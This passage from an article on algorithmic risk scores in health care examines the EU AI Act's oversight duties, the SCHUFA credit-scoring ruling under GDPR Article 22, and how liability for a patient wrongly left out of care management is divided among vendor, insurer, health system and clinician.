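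The European Union regulates the AI systems used in insurance pricing as well as the prices. Its AI Act lists systems for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk. Listed systems that pose little danger can be exempt, but not if they profile people, as an individual risk score does. The Act also lists systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services, including health care. This might cover a public health service that used AI to choose patients for a nurse's help. It is less clear whether a private insurer's use of AI to select patients for care management would count as insurance "risk assessment".

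Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't mention time, but an insurer would struggle to show that it had supported reviewers who had no time to read the cases.

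The Act became law in August 2024, and its original text set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2, 2027. An insurer needs to check the EU's Official Journal for the current date, because the original one may have changed.

### When the score is the decision

The EU's highest court has considered what happens when a person formally decides but a score determines the result, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

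Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision that relies solely on automated processing and affects them significantly. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself be such a decision, if the organisation that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

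The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making the decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't provide one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. A patient could also be left without an explanation if a vendor keeps its formula secret and the doctor sees only the output.

The ruling dealt with credit, so it doesn't settle how the law treats care management. A hospital would dispute that losing a nurse's phone calls affects someone as much as losing a loan. But European data-protection authorities say that decisions about access to health services may be significant. If Article 22 applied, the hospital would need an exception, such as the patient's explicit consent. The exceptions are narrower because the score uses health data.

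A clinician's high rate of agreement with the list doesn't show whether she is making decisions, since she may have checked each case and found the score to be right. A better test is to compare patients just above and just below the cut-off, who are almost identical in every way the score can measure. Suppose the cut-off is 1.80 and the clinic has 200 patients within a few hundredths of a point on each side. If 190 of those above and only 4 of those below are enrolled, the score is determining enrolment, even if a clinician signs the forms. If the figures are 120 and 80, the clinician must be using other information. Any programme that keeps its scores and enrolment records could calculate its own figures.

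The test also reveals an imbalance, since the clinician at least looks at the names above the cut-off but often nobody looks at those below it. Joan, the shift worker whose low spending hid her heart failure, would be excluded on her score of 1.5 alone. A programme that asks a doctor to approve each enrolment provides human review for patients who are about to gain something and leaves refusals to the software. The coverage rules in California and Medicare Advantage instead require a clinician for denials.

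The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind American courts. American rules on coverage mostly specify who must make a decision and what that person must consider. The European court instead looked at what actually determined the result, which is a better way to tell whether oversight is real.

### Who answers for a wrong decision

Four parties contribute to leaving Joan off the list, and each controls something different.

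| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The label, the inputs and the stated purpose | How customers use the score |
| Insurer | The cut-off, coverage decisions and targets for staff | The patient's life at home |
| Health system | Whether to use the score, reviewers' time and ways to refer | How a secret formula works |
| Clinician | The decision about a patient she sees | Who is missing from the list, and whether the label suits the purpose |

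American civil rights law places most of the burden on the insurer and the health system. The HHS Office for Civil Rights holds that they can't transfer their obligations by contract, so a hospital remains responsible when it uses a vendor's score. The anti-discrimination rule binds the vendor only if the vendor itself receives federal health funds. The hospital therefore has the legal duty even though the vendor has much of the information. Hospitals objected to this when HHS proposed the rule, and also said that auditing every algorithm they use would be impractical. A hospital can partly solve the problem when it buys a score by insisting that the contract name the label, allow independent tests and require the vendor to report known faults.

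There are good reasons to hold the last reviewer responsible. She may be the only person who has met the patient, she has professional duties that a software company lacks, and she can stop a mistake before it does harm. If she could always blame the computer, she would have less reason to think for herself. Patients also benefit from having a named person to question, because when four organisations share responsibility, it can easily happen that none of them accepts it.

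A doctor can fairly be held responsible only for what he or she could have known and changed. Joan's doctor can't detect label bias from her score. He can't add her to the programme if it accepts no referrals, and he may never learn that she fell below the cut-off. Holding him responsible would also protect the people who could most easily have prevented the error. A vendor could keep selling a score with the wrong label, and an insurer could keep reviewers short of time, as long as a doctor signed at the end.

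One commenter suggested to HHS that a physician should be liable only if a reasonable physician would have known that a tool's inputs and logic were likely to lead to discrimination. That standard seems about right for hidden faults in a score, but it would be too lenient for facts about the patient. If Joan's doctor knew that she had missed two appointments because she had no car, and could have referred her with a phone call, he should be held responsible for not doing so, whatever her score.

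The vendor should be responsible for the label and for honestly stating what the score can't do. The insurer or health system should be responsible for choosing to use the score, for the cut-off, for testing who is left out, and for the conditions in which its reviewers work. If a manager tells nurses to stay within 1% of a forecast, the organisation has made the decision in advance and should not be able to use a nurse's signature as a defence.
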